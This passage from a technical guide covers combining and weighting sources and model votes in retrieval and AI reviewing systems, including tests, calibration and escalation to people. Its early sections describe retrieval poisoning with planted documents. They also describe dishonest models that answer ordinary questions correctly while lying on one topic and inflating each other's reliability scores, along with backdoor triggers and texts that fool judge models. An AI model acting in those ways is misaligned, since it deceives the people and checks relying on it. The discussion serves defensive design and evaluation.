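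The method would fail in the bridge case. The three pages that give 1931 don't contradict one another, so they form the largest consistent set, and the system would discard the newspaper and the local history site. The guarantee doesn't cover this case because three of the five pages are wrong. Merging the three pages first would leave one page for 1931 and two for 1934.

Many tests still assume only one planted document. The default test in *PRA-RAG* (2026), a newer defence of this kind, includes one among eight. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) compares one planted passage with five. On one set of questions, a single passage led the undefended system to endorse the false claim in 42 of 100 answers, and a keyword-based defence reduced this to 20. With five passages, the same defence helped much less, reducing the number from 59 to 47. A prompt-based defence did worse than no defence,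 with 55 for one passage and 65 for five. But the best of the three defences kept the number to 7 for one passage and 2 for five.

A majority guarantee also covers only the winning answer. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) points out that a retrieval system usually passes on several documents, so a planted one can be included without ranking first.

### When the attacker has the majority

No voting rule can protect the right answer if an attacker controls most of the votes and the system can't tell which ones. An attacker with a minority of the votes can also change the result if honest models make mistakes. Suppose an attacker controls two of five models with equal votes on a question with two candidate answers. The vote is then right only if the other three models are all right. If each of them is right 80% of the time and they err independently, the vote is right on 51% of questions, compared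 with 94% when all five models are honest.

A dishonest model is hard to recognise because it can earn a high reliability score by answering ordinary questions correctly and being wrong only on the topic its controller cares about. If the system estimates reliability from agreement between models, two such models can also raise each other's scores by giving the same answers.

Inspecting the model itself may not help much. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) studied a small open model containing hidden triggers, pieces of text that switch on a planted behaviour. With full access to the model, he could find texts that set off the behaviour about 99% of the time, but recall of the original triggers was about 0.17, barely above the baseline of 0.14. A reviewer would usually not have such access to a commercial model.

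Honest models can also act as a bloc if they share a weakness. Maloyan wrote texts to make judge models return false verdicts, which succeeded up to 73.8% of the time against Gemma-3-4B. A majority vote of seven different models reduced this to 19.3%. The other judges must have been harder to fool, at least with the same texts. If all seven had been as easy to fool as Gemma and had erred independently, the majority would have been wrong about 92% of the time.

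The result that larger juries are more accurate assumes that members err independently and are each right more than half the time, and an attack can break both conditions. In Maloyan's tests, texts that fooled one open model also fooled another up to 62.6% of the time. A designer choosing judges should therefore test them all on the same attack texts and count those that fail together as one vote.

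## Testing whether the weighting helps

Tracing origins, rating documents and capping weights all take time and money, and each step can introduce mistakes. The designer of a reviewing system therefore has to check that the weighted answers are better than a simpler system's, and that the weights depend on evidence rather than on labels or copies.

### Three baselines

A weighted panel should beat three simpler methods on the same questions:

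- the same models with equal weights
- the best single model
- that model with the panel's whole budget, for example by answering each question eight times and keeping its most common answer

*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) compared a majority vote of twelve models with the best of the twelve on medical questions. The vote scored 88.0% and the best model 88.3%. The difference could easily be chance, but the vote cost 10.2 times as much.

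Designers leave out the third baseline most often. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) argues that both sides of the comparison should use the same total compute. It counts each message between models twice, because one model writes it and another reads it. A judge that reads five long reports can therefore use much of the available compute.

Teams of models often lose their advantage over a single model when both have the same budget. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning Under Equal Thinking Token Budgets* (2026) found that one model matched or beat several kinds of team on multi-step questions. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team only tied with the single agent, even with two to three times the compute. *PACE* (2026) reviews other comparisons with similar results.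 One exception is *EvoMAS* (2026), which searches for good team designs and reports a lead of 7.7 points over a single agent with the same budget on programming problems.

Most of these teams divided up the work or debated, so studies of them don't directly test weighted panels. Till, Smeaton and colleagues (2025) came closer in *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations*. They drew about 40 answers per question, either evenly from a team or all from one member, and took the most common answer. Among 586 teams of fairly strong and similar models, 92% were more accurate than their best member, by an average of 1.3%. This was a hard test for the teams because the experimenters picked the best member after seeing the results, while in practice the designer has to pick it beforehand, using other questions. The models were fairly small and are now old.

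### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Economists have compared weighted and plain averages of forecasts for decades. Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, reviewed more than 200 publications and found that in many studies the plain average was the best method or close to it. He left open why. Researchers now call this the forecast combination puzzle, and *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) still describes theoretically optimal weights as performing poorly in practice.

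Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute it to errors in estimating the weights from limited data. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, worked out the mathematics. Suppose two unbiased forecasts get the weights w and 1 − w, and w\* is the best possible value of w. Let V be the variance of the difference between the forecasts. If the estimate of w is right on average and doesn't depend on the current forecasts, the extra error variance is:

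- with equal weights: (w\* − ½)² × V
- with estimated weights: (variance of the estimate) × V

Equal weights therefore win whenever the standard deviation of the estimate is larger than the distance from ½ to w\*.

Weights are worth estimating when the sources differ a lot or the record is long. For example, suppose the errors of two forecasters are independent and have variances of 1 and 1.5. The best weight for the first forecaster is 0.6, which gives a combined variance of 0.600, compared with 0.625 for equal weights. An estimated weight beats equal weights only if its standard deviation is below 0.1, which takes about 23 past forecasts if the errors follow a normal distribution. If the second variance were 4, the best weight would be 0.8 and a handful of past forecasts would be enough.

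Votes have a similar problem. Suppose three independent models are right 80%, 70% and 70% of the time on questions with two possible answers. Their log-odds weights are 1.39, 0.85 and 0.85, so the two weaker models together outvote the strongest, just as they would with equal weights. Both rules are right 82.6% of the time, and no estimated weights can improve on that. But if a short test gave estimates of 90%, 65% and 65%, the first model would outvote the other two, and accuracy would fall to 80%.

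This is consistent with the gains from weighting that Rozza and colleagues measured, because they estimated nine weights from 780 questions and their models differed widely in ability.

Forecasting research also recommends ignoring correlations when estimating weights, which seems to conflict with discounting models that share errors. Clemen reports that weights based on estimated correlations performed poorly, and Smith and Wallis support leaving them out. Each correlation is one more number to estimate from the same few cases. Merging A, B and C because their pages copied one brochure avoids this problem, since the evidence comes from the documents rather than a short record of errors. A designer with little data should therefore merge sources traced to a common origin and give the resulting sources equal weights.

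Two weightings can differ in quality even when a test finds no difference between them. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) shows that when both use the same models, variation in the models can hide even large differences between the weightings. Still, if a reasonable test finds no benefit from unequal weights, equal weights are the sensible choice because they are easier to maintain.

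### Held-out questions and paired comparisons

The designer should test the weights on questions that were not used to estimate them. A random split is often too easy, because questions about the same bridge, or answered from the same page, can end up on both sides. Holding out whole topics is better, because it shows whether weights estimated from questions about bridges also work for questions about hospitals. Splitting by date, for example by estimating on questions up to June and testing on questions from July, shows whether the weights still work after the sources have changed.

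Both methods should answer the same questions, and the comparison should use the questions on which only one of them is right. Suppose the weighted vote and the equal vote each answer 200 questions:

| | Equal vote right | Equal vote wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted vote right | 144 | 20 |
| Weighted vote wrong | 6 | 30 |

On the same 200 questions, the weighted vote scores 82% and the equal vote 75%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 2 to 12 points. It would run from −1 to 15 points if each method had been tested on a separate set of 200 questions. Both methods are right or both are wrong on 174 of the questions, so those give no reason to prefer either. Of the other 26, the weighted vote gets 20 right and the equal vote gets 6. If the methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur only about once in a hundred tests.

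Rozza and colleagues used a paired comparison of this kind and also accounted for uncertainty in the weights. Their jury beat the same rule with weights from the answer key by 0.6 points. The interval was 0.1 to 1.2 when they held the estimated weights fixed, which describes the performance of that one set of weights. It widened to −0.6 to 2.0 when they also resampled the questions used to estimate the weights, which indicates how the whole method might perform with other data.

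### SALUS

Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026), in *SALUS*, describe a system that chooses its own weighting rule by testing several. It looks for errors in the answer keys of benchmarks (standard test sets) in which models translate questions into SQL, a language for querying databases. The steps are:

1. Four models (GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) each write a query for every question. Software runs the queries, and a result that matches the answer key's result counts as a vote that the key is correct.
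2. Another 44 simple rules also vote, for instance by checking whether a question that begins "how many" has a query that counts something. A statistical model estimates the accuracy of these rules from their agreement, much as Dawid–Skene does.
3. The system keeps the 500 tasks with the clearest results, half of them "correct" and half "incorrect", and uses these provisional labels for training.
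4. It learns how reliable each of the four models is on different kinds of query, such as those that join several tables.
5. It tries three ways of estimating these reliabilities with four ways of combining the votes, and chooses by cross-validation. This means splitting the 500 tasks into five parts, training on four and scoring the fifth, and repeating until each part has served as the test.

Zhou and colleagues then compared the results with 298 tasks that people had checked, 200 of them chosen at random. The scores are F1, which combines the share of flagged keys that really were wrong with the share of wrong keys that the system flagged:

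| Method | All 298 tasks | 200 random tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.862 | 0.761 |
| Majority vote | 0.890 | 0.784 |
| SALUS | 0.919 | 0.855 |
| SALUS, trained without the test tasks | 0.896 | 0.822 |

On the random tasks, SALUS beat the majority vote by 0.071 in a paired comparison, with an interval of 0.035 to 0.114. The last row is a stricter test because the normal version's 500 training tasks could include some of the 298 test tasks, with their provisional labels. With those tasks excluded from training, the lead over the majority vote shrank to 0.007 on all the tasks and 0.038 on the random ones. The normal version still suits auditing a fixed benchmark, but the last row is a better guide to performance on new questions.

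The comparison also gave Opus one attempt per task while the panel used four model calls, so it doesn't show whether Opus would have done as well with four attempts.

Cross-validation on provisional labels can't detect an error that the labels share, just as Dawid–Skene couldn't detect the mistakes that A, B and C copied. SALUS was weakest where the models relied on the same faulty data, finding only 4 of the 7 errors caused by inconsistent tables, compared with 127 of the 134 plain mistakes in queries. A designer who chooses a rule this way still needs some human labels to test it.

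Those labels need checking as well. Of the 200 random tasks, 34% had a wrong answer key. With errors that common, a small advantage for one weighting could be due to these mistakes.

### Tests aimed at provenance

A system can score well on ordinary questions and still count copies as evidence, if the copied claims in the test happen to be true. To find out, the designer changes one thing in the input and compares the result with what should have happened:

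| Change | Sound result | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange the source labels on two pages and keep the text | The weights change by the difference in measured reliability | The answer follows the more prestigious name |
| Duplicate one document | Nothing changes | The copied claim becomes more probable |
| Add two pages that cite each other for an invented date | The pages count as one unsourced statement | The system reports two sources |
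| Remove the common origin and keep the pages that copied it | The pages still don't count as separate evidence | Each page becomes a separate origin |
| Replace valid figures with impossible ones | The source loses weight | The source keeps or gains weight |

The label test has two versions. If the tester changes only the name printed on a page, the weights should stay the same, because the system should take its ratings from the address it fetched. If the tester swaps the ratings in the system's table, the weights should change by a known amount. Suppose the table gives the newspaper 0.85 and the travel site 0.70, and these are the only two pages. Swapping the ratings should then lower the probability of 1934 from 71% to 29%. A much larger fall would mean that the names affect the result in some way beyond the ratings.

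Adding duplicates to the test shows whether repetition biases the system. In the bridge case, 1934 has a probability of 88% when the brochure's three descendants count as one source. Every further copy that the system fails to merge adds 0.85 to the weight of 1931, so the probability of 1934 drops to 76%, then 57%, then 36%. The tester should begin with exact copies and go on to paraphrases, which are harder to detect. The tester should also add a page with new evidence, such as council minutes that give 1931, and check that the probability changes, because a system that merged everything would pass the duplicate test but ignore real confirmation.

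The loop is best run in a private copy of the document collection, since other sites may pick up a false page from the open web, as they did with Ray's. In a second version, the tester adds the system's own answer to the collection as an article and asks the question again, and the system should not become more confident.

Removing the brochure is a harder test. The blog and the hotel website are still linked, so they should count as one source, but the system may be unable to connect the travel site to them. It should then report two probabilities for 1934, 88% if the travel site shares the missing origin and 76% if it doesn't. A system that treats all three pages as separate would report 57%. If the tester removes the brochure and all its descendants, only D and E remain, and the probability should rise to 94%.

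A tester who uses impossible statistics also needs the valid versions as a control, to tell whether the system detected the error or treats statistics in general as unreliable.

Models don't always give the same answer twice, so the tester should first run the unchanged input several times. When Zhou and colleagues reran their four models eight times on 15 questions, between 3% and 8% of the verdicts differed from the original, depending on the model. A change in the input matters only if it changes the verdicts more often than that. Each test needs many questions, because testers can't measure a rate from a single one such as the bridge question.

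### Calibration

A system is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. Of the answers to which it gives 70%, about 70% should be right. To check this, the designer groups answers to test questions by their stated probability. Here is an invented example with 200 answers:

| Stated probability | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| 70% | 50 | 35 | 70% |
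| 90% | 60 | 45 | 75% |
| 99% | 50 | 40 | 80% |

The two lower groups are well calibrated, but in the two upper groups confidence exceeds accuracy by 15 and 19 points. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap weighted by the number of answers in each group, is 9.25 points. With only 50 or 60 answers in a group, the share of correct answers is uncertain by about 11 points either way, so the upper gaps are probably real but their exact size is unclear.

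Counting copies as separate evidence can produce this kind of overconfidence. The designer could test for this cause by checking whether most of the overconfident answers are based on several pages from one origin. If so, better tracing should fix the problem. Otherwise, the designer can correct the numbers by reporting 80% whenever the system calculates 99%, and test the correction on new questions.

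Rozza and colleagues' jury had a calibration error of 22.3 points. This almost exactly equals the difference between its average confidence and its accuracy, so the jury was overconfident at nearly every confidence level. They say its probabilities need correcting before anyone uses them as confidence scores. The jury still chose good answers, which is possible because a rule can rank the candidates correctly while exaggerating the differences between them.

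Besides being calibrated, the probabilities should be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. In the example, 144 of the 200 answers are right, so a system that gave every answer a probability of 72% would be perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities wouldn't help anyone choose which answers to check.

### When to decline or ask a person

Once the probabilities are calibrated, the decision to ask a person depends on cost. If p is the probability that the answer is right, a check is worthwhile when

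(1 − p) × cost of a wrong answer > cost of the check

Suppose a wrong opening date on a printed sign would cost £200 to fix and a librarian charges £20 to look it up. At 88%, the expected cost of an error is £24, so the system should pass the question to the librarian. At 94% it is £12, and the system should answer. (This assumes that the librarian always finds the right date.)

Some cases need human review whatever the probability, such as when the winning answer depends on an unknown origin or a disputed rating, or when the system couldn't open the pages. The reviewer should receive the claim record and the competing dates, because the answer alone would give them nothing to check. If nobody can find the designer's minimum number of independent origins, the system should decline to answer and explain what is missing.

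A rule for when the system should decline to answer needs its own test. In the calibration example, a system that answered only when its confidence was 90% or above would answer 110 questions and get 77% right, compared with 72% when it answers everything. It would also withhold 59 correct answers. With a 99% threshold, it would answer 50 questions and get 80% right, which is too small an improvement to justify declining three-quarters of all the questions.

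Some systems decline to answer when the models' answers vary a lot. In tests by Till and colleagues, all 586 teams of models beat their best member on a measure of accuracy that lets the system skip the questions where its answers are least consistent. But checking for consistency can't detect a shared source, because models that had all read the brochure would agree on 1931 whether or not it was right.

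### When to restart a record

A reliability estimate describes one version of a model with particular settings and tools. It needs to be restarted when the developer releases a new version or the designer changes the prompt, search tool or document collection. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) lists changes over time among the reasons estimated weights are unreliable.

Because some model updates come without notice, Nananukul and Kejriwal logged the exact model identifier, the settings and the time of every request. A designer can also rerun a fixed set of questions every week. If a model normally changes 5 of 100 answers between runs and suddenly changes 20, something has probably changed, even if the model's name is the same. These questions should stay private so that they don't end up in the model's training data.

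After a restart, the old record can still serve as a weak prior, like the starting values for publishers. Error correlations need new estimates too, because an update can make two models more alike. Until the new record is long enough, it's safer to merge sources with a common origin and then use equal weights.

The same applies when the material under review changes. After the maintainers of one SQL benchmark corrected some of its answer keys, Zhou and colleagues measured SALUS again on the same 200 tasks. It found 86% of the wrong keys, down from 91%, and wrongly flagged 9% of the correct keys, down from 11%. The old figures would have given a wrong estimate of how many errors remained.

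### Symptoms and checks

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted votes do no better than equal votes | Too little data, or models of similar reliability | Estimate the weights on two halves of the data and compare them |
| The panel loses to its best member on the same budget | The other models add cost but little information | Remove one model at a time |
| The gain disappears on new questions | Weights that fit only the old topics or dates | Hold out whole topics and later dates |
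| Answers given 99% are often wrong | Copies counted as separate sources | Duplicate a document, then remove the common origin |
| The answer changes with the name on a page | Too much credit for authority | Exchange the labels and keep the text |
| Models rate one another highly but fail on known answers | Shared errors | Compare their wrong answers |
| Declining many questions barely raises accuracy | Confidence that doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones | Measure accuracy at several thresholds |
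| Many answers change within a week | An update to a model or search tool | Rerun the fixed questions and compare the logs |
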